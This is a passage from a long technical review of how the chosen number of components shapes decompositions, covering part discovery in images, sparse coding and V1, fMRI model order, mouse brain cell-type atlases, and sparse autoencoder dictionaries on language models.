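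*Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* assumes instead that a part has roughly one colour. Dropping this assumption reduced agreement with human labels from 46.0 to 38.5 on birds and from 44.8 to 31.3 on fashion photographs, where a shirt or a pair of trousers often has one colour. According to the paper, the assumption fails for striped clothes and car wheels.

van der Klis and colleagues require only that each part appear somewhere in a batch of images, but they add a prior on shape, the concentration loss:

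$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\sigma_v^2(A^k)+\sigma_h^2(A^k)\right].$$

Here $A^k$ is the attention map of part $k$, and $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$ are its vertical and horizontal variances. The loss is lowest when the map is concentrated in one small spot. For a disc-shaped part, the loss grows in proportion to the disc's area. Two equal patches a distance $D$ apart give a loss of at least $D^2/4$, however small they are, so the loss discourages a part that includes both wheels of a car or several flowers on a branch.

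*PDiscoFormer* replaces this with a total variation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{i,j}\left|\nabla a^k_{ij}\right| .$$

The grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the extra part is the background, and $\nabla a^k_{ij}$ measures how much the weight for part $k$ changes from one location to the next. The change is zero wherever the weight is constant, so the loss mostly measures the length of the boundaries between parts. A part can consist of several pieces, and the distance between them doesn't affect the loss.

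This makes almost no assumptions about the shape or size of parts, though *PDiscoFormer* describes it as making none. The loss still penalises long boundaries more than short ones. Dividing a wing into three parts adds boundaries inside the wing, so the loss is slightly biased towards coarser divisions.

*Unsupervised Part Discovery by Unsupervised Disentanglement* (Braun, Esser and Ommer, 2020) had already used a similar prior, which penalises the squared change in the scores from which the weights are computed. Squaring penalises a sharp edge more than a gradual slope of the same height, whereas total variation penalises both equally. The paper also added a second penalty to push each pixel towards a single part.

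### Testing the shape priors on the same network

*PDiscoFormer* compares the concentration loss with total variation on the same network, DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. The results differ most on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, many of which show several flowers with irregular petals. The parts of these flowers have no human labels, so the score is foreground overlap, which is the area shared by the discovered parts and the flower, divided by the total area the two cover. The table also includes results for ResNet-101, an older kind of network trained on labelled images.

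| Shape prior and network | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, DINOv2 | 73.6% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| Compactness, DINOv2 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Total variation, ResNet-101 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Compactness, ResNet-101 | 19.0% | 34.8% | 49.1% |

On DINOv2, the method mattered far more than the number of parts, $K$. With the compactness prior and eight parts, the classifier identified 97.4% of the flowers correctly, even though its parts missed most of the flower. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the parts correspond to anything in the object.

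The methods in the first two rows differ in more than the shape prior, so those rows don't isolate its effect. For example, *PDiscoFormer* adds a loss that requires some background in every image, usually near the edges, and another that pushes each location towards a single part. The paper also reports a cleaner test on two other collections, which removes only total variation. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares the discovered parts with human labels and is about 0 for chance agreement and 100 for a perfect match. On PartImageNet, a mixed collection of animals and vehicles, the score fell from 59.3 to 25.4 with 25 parts. On birds, whose parts are mostly compact, it fell only from 55.8 to 51.8 with 16 parts.

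The result for flowers reverses on ResNet-101, where training with the total variation loss collapsed and the classifier was right less than 9% of the time. *PDiscoFormer* concludes that a network of this kind needs a strict shape prior to produce consistent parts, while DINOv2 has already learned enough about images to do without one. The best assumption about size therefore depends on both the network that supplies the features and the objects in the photographs.

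### What more parts add

On birds, *PDiscoFormer* finds finer parts as $K$ rises. With four parts, it groups the beak and legs together, and with 16 it distinguishes several regions of the wing. Its accuracy at identifying the species is 89.1% with four parts, 88.8% with eight and 88.7% with 16, so accuracy gives almost no reason to choose one $K$ over another. With the compactness prior, going from four parts to 16 raises accuracy from 86.2% to 87.5% on ResNet-101 but lowers it from 88.6% to 84.0% on DINOv2.

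*PDiscoFormer*'s agreement with human labels, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rises from 25 to 43 to 56 as the number of parts, $K$, goes from four to eight to 16. The people who labelled these photographs marked 15 body parts on each bird. A method that returns four parts can't match 15 labels closely, even if its parts are sensible, so the score partly measures how close $K$ is to the annotators' own choice. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* leaves $K$ to the user, who may want to divide a person into arms, legs, torso and head, or to separate the hands and fingers as well.

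With $K = 2$, the two parts found in flower images neatly match the corolla (the petals) and the calyx (the green base). Larger values of $K$ tend to divide the flower too finely.

Results on PartImageNet provide some evidence that a larger $K$ doesn't always make a method divide an object more finely. *PDiscoFormer* ran with $K$ set to 8, 25 and 50, and the number of parts it used on any one broad class, such as cars or snakes, stayed almost the same. This observation comes from looking at example images rather than from a count.

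A likely explanation is that the extra parts go to different kinds of objects. PartImageNet has 11 broad classes, each with two to five labelled parts, for a total of 41. If there are only eight prototypes, the classes have to share them. When van der Klis and colleagues set their method to eight parts, it used one for the heads of mammals and birds and another for the heads of reptiles and amphibians. With 50 parts, snake heads could have their own. In that case, increasing $K$ still affects granularity, but it makes the categories narrower rather than the regions smaller. A "head" part becomes a "snake head" part that covers the same pixels.

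The extra parts may also go to things outside the object. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), parts became finer as $K$ rose on bird photographs, but not on photographs of cats and dogs. With one part, the method covered both animals. With two, the second part marked objects that often appeared near cats and dogs in the training images, and with eight, more parts were spurious in this way. Van der Klis and colleagues found that Huang and Li's method relied on only two or three parts per bird whether $K$ was 4 or 16, and gave most of the others to the background.

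Two methods can also divide the same object differently with the same $K$, depending on what the network learned to do. Van der Klis and colleagues compared two methods on photographs of celebrities, setting each to find four parts. The first, which used features from a network trained without labels, tended to put the whole face in one part and things like hair and clothing in the others. Their own method, which was trained to tell the celebrities apart, separated the areas around the two eyes.

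### Concepts inside an image classifier

All these methods use a network's features to divide up objects. Other researchers decompose a classifier's activations to find out which concepts it relies on, which is closer to what people hope to do with SAEs. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* describes an early example by Collins and colleagues, which applies NMF to the activations of a trained image network. It also shows that clustering such activations can fail. K-means with four clusters, run on several layers of one network, produced some clusters that picked out the boundaries between regions rather than the regions themselves. Each activation summarises a patch of the image, and a patch containing the edge of a wing can look more like other edges than like the rest of the wing.

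ACE (2019) cuts images of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the classifier, and groups the resulting activations with k-means. The analyst's choices of segment size and number of clusters both affect granularity. CRAFT (2023) applies NMF to the activations for small crops of the images. If a concept seems too broad, the analyst can decompose it again, using an earlier layer of the network, to get several narrower concepts.

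Both methods also estimate how much each concept matters to the classifier's decision, so they give more information about the classifier than a list of image parts would. However, a broad concept and the narrower ones inside it can all matter to the same decision.

### Letting the user choose, or returning several levels

General-purpose segmentation tools often let the user choose the level of detail. A click on a shirt button could refer to the button, the shirt or the person wearing it, so Meta's Segment Anything (2023) returns three masks for a single click. GraCo (2024) lets the user set the granularity with a number.

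*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) points out that networks trained without labels give similar features to locations within the same part, but that features from different parts of an object are also very similar. This makes the boundaries between parts less consistent. The features alone may only weakly indicate where one part ends and the next begins, which helps to explain why priors have so much influence.

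*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) finds $K$ coarse parts and divides each into a fixed set of sub-parts, which compete only with each other for the coarse part's area. During training, a penalty favours a balanced division, so that one sub-part doesn't cover the whole area. A single run gives both heads and pieces of heads, but the analyst still has to set the number of parts at each level. The balancing penalty is also a size prior, and it may suit some parts badly, such as an eye, which takes up much less than an equal share of a head.

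## What has neuroscience learned from changing the number of components?

Neuroscientists choose a number of components when they decompose photographs, brain scans or the gene activity of cells. They can often compare the result with a separate measurement, such as a recording from a neuron or a cell's position in the brain. These comparisons have ruled out some numbers and many individual components, but they have rarely singled out one number.

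### Sparse codes and cells in the visual cortex

A neuron in the primary visual cortex, or V1, responds to light in one small part of the visual field. Its receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that affects it there. Many of these neurons, called simple cells, have receptive fields that resemble a short edge or bar at a particular angle.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that sparse dictionary learning can produce such patterns from photographs alone. They learned 192 units from patches of 16 × 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural scenery. As in an SAE, training balanced the error in rebuilding each patch against a sparsity penalty.

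Most of the units learned by sparse coding were small edges at various positions, angles and sizes. On average, they covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells in V1. They were also 1.3 times as long as they were wide on average, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Principal component analysis gave patterns that spread over the whole patch, most of which don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the cortex. Receptive fields recorded in monkey V1 also include round blobs and patterns with many stripes, which the early sparse coding models failed to reproduce.

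The kinds of features a dictionary learns from natural images depend partly on its size. After filtering, a 16 × 16 patch has about 100 independent dimensions, so 100 units are just enough to describe any patch. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland compared a dictionary of that size with others 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, and let 10%, 5% or 1% of the units be active at once. The 100 units were nearly all edges of similar proportions. When there were more units, or fewer were allowed to be active, they formed several distinct groups. The largest dictionary, with 1,024 units and the fewest active at once, contained long ridges, round blobs of various sizes, and gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes.

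The larger dictionary contained kinds of units that the smaller one lacked, whereas adding centres when clustering people by height only divides the same range more finely. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that ridges describe long contours, while blobs describe corners and the ends of lines. A small dictionary can represent all of these only by combining short edges. When few units may be active, a separate unit for a corner is useful, much as a separate unit for the double bar was in Hoyer's experiment.

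A unit's meaning also depends on the rest of the dictionary. A blob may overlap a long edge enough that it would respond strongly if it were the only unit available, but the sparse code will use a ridge instead and leave the blob at zero. An active blob therefore means that it describes that spot better than the ridges and gratings do. If the analyst trained a dictionary without ridges, an identical blob could be active on many more patches.

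These changes may make little difference to how well a dictionary performs. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) again found new types of units as the dictionary approached ten times the size of the input, but the larger dictionaries were only modestly better at removing noise from images. Someone choosing the size by denoising performance alone would have had little reason to pick the dictionary with the more varied units.

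### A stricter rule, and a comparison with monkeys

A stricter form of sparsity had a similar effect with a smaller dictionary. The original penalty reduces total activity but lets many units stay slightly active. Rehn and Sommer designed a network that instead limits the number of active units, as L0 does. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) recount in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* that this network learned the full range of shapes found in V1 with a dictionary only three times the size of the input. No earlier sparse coding method had matched the recordings quantitatively.

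The monkey recordings also determined the sparsity level in that comparison, since both the new network and the original method used whichever level matched the recordings most closely. The new network's success is therefore a little less impressive. The original method's failure is more significant, because it produced no blobs or fields with many stripes even at the best setting tried.

Zylberberg and colleagues obtained the same variety from a network of 1,536 model neurons, six times the number of pixels in a patch. Each neuron either fired or stayed silent, and learned only from information available at its own connections. To compare the network with macaque monkeys, they fitted Gabor functions (striped patterns that fade towards the edges) to both sets of receptive fields. The model's receptive fields covered the whole range of shapes found in the monkeys. However, the fit worked for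 only 116 of the 250 recorded cells, so the comparison leaves out more than half.

They also point out that a network with six times as many units as inputs isn't really twice as large as Rehn and Sommer's, which had three times as many. Rehn and Sommer's units could take positive or negative values, but a firing neuron can send only one kind of signal. It takes two neurons to do the work of one such unit, so the number of units in Rehn and Sommer's network doubles if each neuron counts as a unit.

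The recordings are good evidence against a small dictionary with a loose sparsity rule as a model of V1. They don't show which dictionary size is right, because several combinations of size and sparsity rule produce varied receptive field shapes. The cause of the variety is also uncertain. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* reports more variety with 1,000 model neurons than with 50, but attributes the variety mainly to the statistics of the input.

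In a brain, though, anatomy partly determines the number of units. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained networks to classify photographs and varied the number of units in the early layers. With many more units than pixels, these layers developed edge-like receptive fields. With very few, they developed fields with a round centre and a contrasting surround, like those of the cells that send signals from the eye to the brain. The optic nerve has room for only a limited number of fibres, which anatomists can count, so a model of the eye can have the wrong number of units in a way that a division of people into height groups can't.

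### Brain networks at different model orders

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, or voxels. Even when a person lies still with nothing to do, the signals in some distant regions rise and fall together. Researchers call such groups of regions networks, and often look for them with independent component analysis (ICA), which writes the recording as

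$$X=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k s_k^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $X$ has a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. Each component has a map $s_k$, which shows where it is in the brain, and a time course $a_k$, which shows how strong it is at each moment. ICA uses the same kind of matrix product as k-means and dictionary learning, but looks for maps that are as statistically independent as possible, so that a voxel's value on one map is little help in predicting its value on another. The analyst sets the number of components, $K$, which neuroscientists call the model order. According to *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, the results can range from single regions a few millimetres across to networks that span the brain, depending on $K$.

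In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) applied ICA to scans of 1,084 people, using model orders (numbers of components) from 2 to 300. For the lowest orders, they compared the components with Yeo and colleagues' well-known map of seven networks. The table shows the correlation between each of five of those networks and its best-matching component.

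| Model order | Default mode | Frontoparietal control | Somatomotor | Visual | Limbic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.09 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

With two components, one combined visual areas with areas involved in attention, and the other covered mostly control areas. Some networks split as the number of components rose. At 10 components, the somatomotor network, which handles touch and movement, divided into a face part and a body part, so its correlation with the reference map fell from 0.66 to 0.37 even though the network was still present. As with the bird parts, the score partly measures whether the analyst's number of components is close to the number of networks in the reference map.

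But raising the order did more than subdivide existing components. The somatomotor network was missing at orders 2 and 3 and appeared whole at order 4, while the other networks hardly changed. At order 7, a single component covered the frontoparietal control network in both hemispheres. At order 8, only the right half remained, and the left half returned at order 9. The limbic network didn't appear at any order up to 10.

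Wylie and colleagues checked whether the somatomotor signal was absent from the data. They ran ICA with two components, subtracted the more stable one from everyone's scans, and repeated the procedure. After three rounds, a component closely resembling the somatomotor network emerged, which showed that the data had contained the signal. A unit's absence from a decomposition is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks it.

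The results can also depend on a less visible setting, the number of dimensions researchers keep when they compress the scans with principal component analysis before running ICA. This normally equals the number of components. When Wylie and colleagues kept 30 dimensions but still extracted only two components, the maps were unlike any of the others and were no longer centred on grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies.

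Stability didn't help Wylie and colleagues choose an order either. At each order, they drew 50 new samples from the 1,084 people and measured how consistently each component reappeared, on an index where 1 means perfect agreement. The median was above 0.95 at every order from 2 to 300, but some components scored much lower, including one that scored 0.66 at order 30. Part of the instability seems to come from networks that are about to split, because the whole network appears in some samples and its halves in others. They conclude that no order is inherently better than another, although they note that at the popular order of 20, every major network or its subdivisions appeared and every component was stable.

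### Checking components against anatomy and behaviour

Anatomy gives firmer grounds for rejecting individual components. At order 30 and above, some of Wylie and colleagues' components lay mainly in white matter, which is largely connecting fibres, and at order 50 and above, some lay in the fluid around the brain. Others were thin spikes, about ten voxels long and rarely more than three wide, running in the direction in which the scanner takes its slices. None of these is likely to be a brain network. At every order, though, most components passed these checks.

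Behaviour is another possible check on the number of components. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* used a database of experiments in which people performed tasks to examine how strongly each component was associated with different kinds of behaviour. Decompositions into 20 and 70 components gave the most informative results. But the components made sense at every number tested, so the paper calls neither superior and recommends using several.

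Studies of patients have settled on very different numbers:

- *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms*, a study of depression, used 75 components, partly to make its results comparable with earlier work.
- *Coactivation pattern analysis reveals altered salience network dynamics in children with autism* used 100, on the grounds that lower orders don't always separate networks and higher ones can divide them too finely. Two of the researchers then inspected the components and kept 69.
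- *Abnormal Dynamic Functional Connectivity in Patients With End-Stage Renal Disease* used 23, a number it obtained automatically with minimum description length. It also preferred a low order because such components agree better with earlier maps of the brain.

Two such studies may both report a change in "the salience network" and mean different pieces of the brain.

### Parcels that shift with the task

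Many researchers prefer a parcellation, which divides the cortex into non-overlapping regions called parcels. Some parcellations come in several resolutions. Yeo and colleagues' map has versions with seven and 17 networks, and a popular atlas by Schaefer and colleagues has versions with 100 to 1,000 parcels. Users can choose a resolution, but they have to justify the choice on other grounds.

Constable (2026) reports in *Structure–function relationships across scales* that most human atlases have between 100 and 400 regions, and a few have as many as 5,000. When researchers use the connections between regions to predict behaviour, the choice of atlas makes little difference between about 200 and 400 regions. They therefore can't use success at prediction to tell which of those atlases has the right boundaries.

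Anatomy supports some boundaries strongly. V1, for example, has a distinctive arrangement of cells and responds distinctively to visual stimuli. Borders are much less clear outside the areas that handle the senses and movement. Even in macaques, where researchers can study cells and their connections in detail, at least six atlases are in common use. Different anatomical measurements can also put borders in different places. Constable notes that the density of receptors, the molecules that receive chemical signals, rarely changes at exactly the same places as the cortical layers seen under a microscope.

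The boundaries between regions may also change with the task. Salehi and colleagues, among others, computed a new parcellation for each task people performed in the scanner. The parcels changed consistently enough that a program could identify the task from the parcellation. The effect remained even with 5,000 regions. Constable concludes that no single atlas of functional regions exists, because different groups of neurons work together under different conditions.

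Critics reply that the algorithm could be exaggerating a small change. A slight shift in one region's activity might greatly change the best division of the whole cortex, even if most of the cortex is doing what it did before. Constable answers that when researchers keep the parcels fixed, the connections inside them also change enough to reveal the task. This is good evidence that activity changes within parcels, so it isn't safe to assume they are uniform. It is weaker evidence that the boundaries move, because an oversensitive algorithm could exaggerate a real change in the same way every time, and a program could still identify the task from the resulting parcels.

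The shifts also seem to be smaller than the differences between people, at least in the auditory cortex. *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* divided each participant's auditory cortex into parcels separately, at rest and during listening tasks. A person's parcels during a task overlapped more with their own parcels at rest than with other people's parcels during the task. Parcels from two resting scans of the same person usually overlapped even more, so the task had some effect, but a person's parcels may still be stable enough to be worth mapping.

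### How many types of brain cell are there?

Cell types can be checked against the richest set of outside evidence. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in each cell by counting the RNA molecules made from each gene. Researchers then cluster the cells by gene activity. Clustering programs usually link each cell to its most similar neighbours and look for communities in the resulting network, with a resolution parameter like the $\gamma$ used for modularity. The programs repeat the search inside each community, and a merging rule rejoins clusters that too few genes distinguish. For example, two clusters that differ clearly in six genes stay separate if the rule requires four such genes, but merge if it requires eight.

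In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) clustered about 4.3 million mouse brain cells in repeated rounds and got 5,283 clusters. They then grouped similar clusters into supertypes, subclasses and classes. They measured similarity using only the genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, because these gave the clearest picture of how clusters across the brain were related. After reviewing the results, they removed clusters that looked like noise, added some cell types that the original data had largely missed, and moved a small fraction of clusters to other groups.

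*Single-cell DNA methylome and 3D multi-omic atlas of the adult mouse brain* seems to use an earlier version of the same taxonomy, which shows how much the levels can change in revision:

| Level | Apparent earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 32 | 34 |
| Subclasses | 306 | 338 |
| Supertypes | 1,045 | 1,201 |
| Clusters | 5,200 | 5,322 |

The number of clusters rose by 2% and the number of supertypes by 15%, so the middle levels seem to depend more on how analysts choose to group the clusters.

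Yao and colleagues found relatively few types of neurons in the upper part of the brain, with large differences between them, and many closely related types in the lower part. Two neighbouring clusters at the same level of the hierarchy may therefore differ greatly in one region and only slightly in another. The researchers also described seven broad "neighbourhoods" of related cells, but kept them out of the hierarchy because they overlap.

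### Testing the splits between cell types

Yao and colleagues tested the clusters by training a classifier on four-fifths of the cells and using it to assign the rest, repeating this until every cell had been assigned. The median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. The lower accuracy for clusters suggests that many cells lie near a border between them. The 98% is weaker evidence of distinct subclasses than it appears, because the classifier used the same kind of data that defined the groups. A classifier given people's heights could assign them to five height groups almost perfectly, even if heights formed one smooth range.

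Ordinary statistical tests have the same problem. If a program divides cells by the activity of certain genes, a test on those genes will almost always find a difference between the two groups. A fairer test would compare the split with one made in a single population, much as the gap statistic does, and failing it would be a reason to merge the clusters. But the result depends on sample size, as it does for BIC, so with millions of cells the researcher still has to decide how large a difference justifies a separate type.

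Location provides a more independent check on the clusters. Yao and colleagues measured the activity of 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells that were still in place in 59 slices of a mouse brain, and matched each cell to a cluster. Clusters with distinctive gene activity tended to occupy distinctive places, which would be unlikely if the clusters were arbitrary. The check isn't completely independent, since the researchers chose the 500 genes because they separated the clusters well, and considered location when they revised the taxonomy. Finding two clusters in different places supports the split between them, but finding them in the same place doesn't rule it out, because two real types can be neighbors.

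*Single-cell DNA methylome and 3D multi-omic atlas of the adult mouse brain* grouped cells using chemical marks on their DNA, which help to control gene activity, and matched these groups to 4,669 of the 5,200 clusters (90%). This is strong evidence that the clusters reflect more than noise in the RNA counts. But the procedure aligned the new data with existing clusters, so the chemical marks alone might not have produced the same divisions. Yao and colleagues also cite studies in which cells of the same genetic type had similar shapes and electrical behaviour. Such evidence is much harder to collect for thousands of clusters.

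### What remains a convention

Independent measurements are most decisive when a unit is wrong at any granularity, like a "brain network" that lies in fluid. They can also support a split, for example by showing that two clusters of cells live in different places. They are least helpful when they support both a broad unit and the narrower ones inside it, because evidence that the split is real doesn't make the broader unit false. For example, the frontoparietal control network and its two halves all correspond to recognisable parts of the brain, and a subclass of neurons can have a characteristic location while each of its clusters has a narrower one.

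Researchers often handle the remaining choice by agreeing on a standard. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* notes that researchers have called for a standard set of atlases, which would make studies easier to compare. *Longitudinal single-subject neuroimaging study reveals effects of daily environmental, physiological, and lifestyle* uses group atlases partly for this reason.

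Repeating the analysis with other units is a better safeguard. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity* first used Schaefer's atlas, which comes from scans of people who were awake, and then replicated its results with an atlas drawn from anatomical landmarks, whose parcels should not change under anaesthesia. The replication shows that the finding doesn't depend on which of the two atlases is used, though it doesn't show that either set of parcels matches the brain's natural units.

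A standard can also come to be treated as fact. *Representation Methods of Transcriptomics with Applications in Neuroimmune Biology* describes how clustering, marker gene selection and expert decisions produced an atlas of mouse cell types, and then uses the atlas as a benchmark for computational methods. This is reasonable because the atlas has passed several independent checks, but scores against it depend partly on granularity, as they did for bird parts.

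## What happens to a language model's features when the dictionary grows?

Neuroscientists can check a component against anatomy. Researchers who train SAEs on language models have much less to check features against, so they have mostly compared SAEs of different sizes with each other.

### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed a tiny one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 latents, a single latent was active on all base64 text. With 4,096, three latents covered the same text, and with 16,384, many more did. They called this replacement of one latent by several "feature splitting".

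Two of the three latents were easy to interpret, since one preferred letters and the other digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The split between letters and digits reflects a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another in base64, and the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent does. The two latents otherwise favour largely the same next tokens, so the single broad latent wasn't a mistake either.

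In other cases the broad latent looks like a mistake. A small dictionary may contain a latent that fires on the token "P" at the start of any word. It would be odd for the model to use neurons for this, because it can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without them. Larger dictionaries have separate latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues think that the model had learned only these narrower features, and that the small dictionary combined them into one latent.

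"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that there is an ideal set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. On this view, the model gives similar features similar directions, and a dictionary with too few latents covers each cluster of features with one or two. If this is right, dictionary size matters less than it seems to, because a small dictionary would describe roughly the same features as a large one in less detail.

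Bricken and colleagues traced the latents for mathematics and physics through three dictionary sizes and found that latents merged as well as split. A narrow latent could descend from several broad ones, so the latents did not form the family tree that would result if larger dictionaries only subdivided the latents of smaller ones.

### Concepts that small dictionaries lack

A smaller dictionary can also fail as a summary of a larger one by leaving out whole subjects. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Many latents split as the SAEs grew. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and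 none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to them.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 words in each category. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had their own latent, while rare ones didn't. A word had an even chance of having one when its share of the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. (Many latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so the largest SAE had only about 12 million live ones.) By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take around a billion live latents. Dictionary size therefore partly determines how rare a concept can be and still get its own latent, regardless of what the model knows about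 it.

Even the largest SAE seemed to have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They looked at just the five most active latents for each name, so they may have missed some. They also point out that an SAE could represent a place without a dedicated latent. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

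*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar gaps for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE with about 16,000 latents had none whose label contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", and it failed at a task that depended on such concepts. An SAE with about 65,000 latents did better.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

These examples show that larger dictionaries both split old latents and add new ones, but not how much they do of each. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to find out. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 SAEs, which have 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

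An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so it is possible to take a latent from one SAE and add it to another. For each pair of SAEs, the method works as follows:

1. Compare each latent in the larger SAE with all the latents in the smaller one, and record the highest cosine similarity between their decoder directions.
2. If this is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
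3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one by one, and measure the change in reconstruction error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles, which sorts the latents into families. Then swap whole families, taking out the smaller SAE's members and putting in the larger SAE's.

A little algebra shows what the third step measures. Let $r=x-\hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the smaller SAE fails to rebuild. Suppose the added latent has a direction $d'$ of length one and is active with strength $f'$. Apart from a negligible change in the constant term, the new error is

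$$\|r-f'd'\|^2=\|r\|^2-2f'(r\cdot d')+f'^2 .$$

The error falls only if $r\cdot d'$ is greater than $f'/2$, which means that more than half of what the latent contributes must be missing from the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the smaller SAE already captures the information, $r\cdot d'$ is close to zero and the error rises by about $f'^2$, because the stitched SAE now adds the same information twice.

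In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on this work, give the effect of adding each latent separately:

| Latents in the larger SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Both SAEs have higher error than usual on text where the "make sure" latent is active, but the increase is about twice as large in the smaller one (0.59 against 0.29). The smaller SAE apparently loses some of the information about this phrase rather than spreading it over other latents.

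Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error. Swapping families almost always reduced the number of active latents, but most swaps increased the error. By adding novel latents first and then swapping families, Leask and colleagues could move gradually through SAEs of increasing size, from 768 latents to 12,288.

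This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. It also suggests that a small dictionary doesn't summarise a large one, since a summary would have close matches for most of the 657. Randomness in training doesn't explain the result, because 94% of latents had a close match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size.

### How much depends on the threshold?

The line between novel and reconstruction latents is somewhat blurry. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, so they must have contained something that the smaller SAE lacked. The threshold of 0.7 correctly predicted whether the error would rise or fall for 80% of the latents. Bussmann and Leask call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it after looking at the results, because it is around the point where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it.

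Since the threshold for Gemma was 0.4, a latent whose best match has a cosine similarity of 0.5 is novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent in Gemma. The figure of 657 is best read as a description of one pair of SAEs, not as evidence that about 43% of a dictionary is new whenever the dictionary doubles in size.

Each added latent also raises L0, the average number of latents active at once, and an SAE with more active latents can usually rebuild activations more accurately. Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from SAEs of many sizes into one, called Frankenstein's SAE. With 40,214 latents, it had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but it used far more latents at once. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that training an SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also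 have lowered the error.

I don't think this undermines the main result, because adding a reconstruction latent raises L0 too, and two-thirds of those made the error worse.

 Higher L0 alone would have helped both groups.

Stitching can show that an SAE with 768 latents lacks something, but only by comparing it with a larger SAE, so it can't test the largest one. The error was still falling between the SAE with 12,288 latents (1.46) and the largest, with 98,304 (1.14), which suggests that the 12,288-latent SAE also lacked something. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and had no SAEs as large as those of Templeton and colleagues. Their results therefore leave open whether a large enough dictionary would be complete.

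### Taking latents apart

Even if a complete dictionary existed, its latents might not be the smallest units. While stitching, Leask and colleagues noticed that some latents in a larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one. This would happen if the larger SAE had combined them, for example by replacing "blue" and "square" with a single latent for blue squares, so that representing a blue square takes one active latent instead of two.

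To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. They called it a meta-SAE. An ordinary SAE breaks down the model's activations, while a meta-SAE breaks down the latents themselves:

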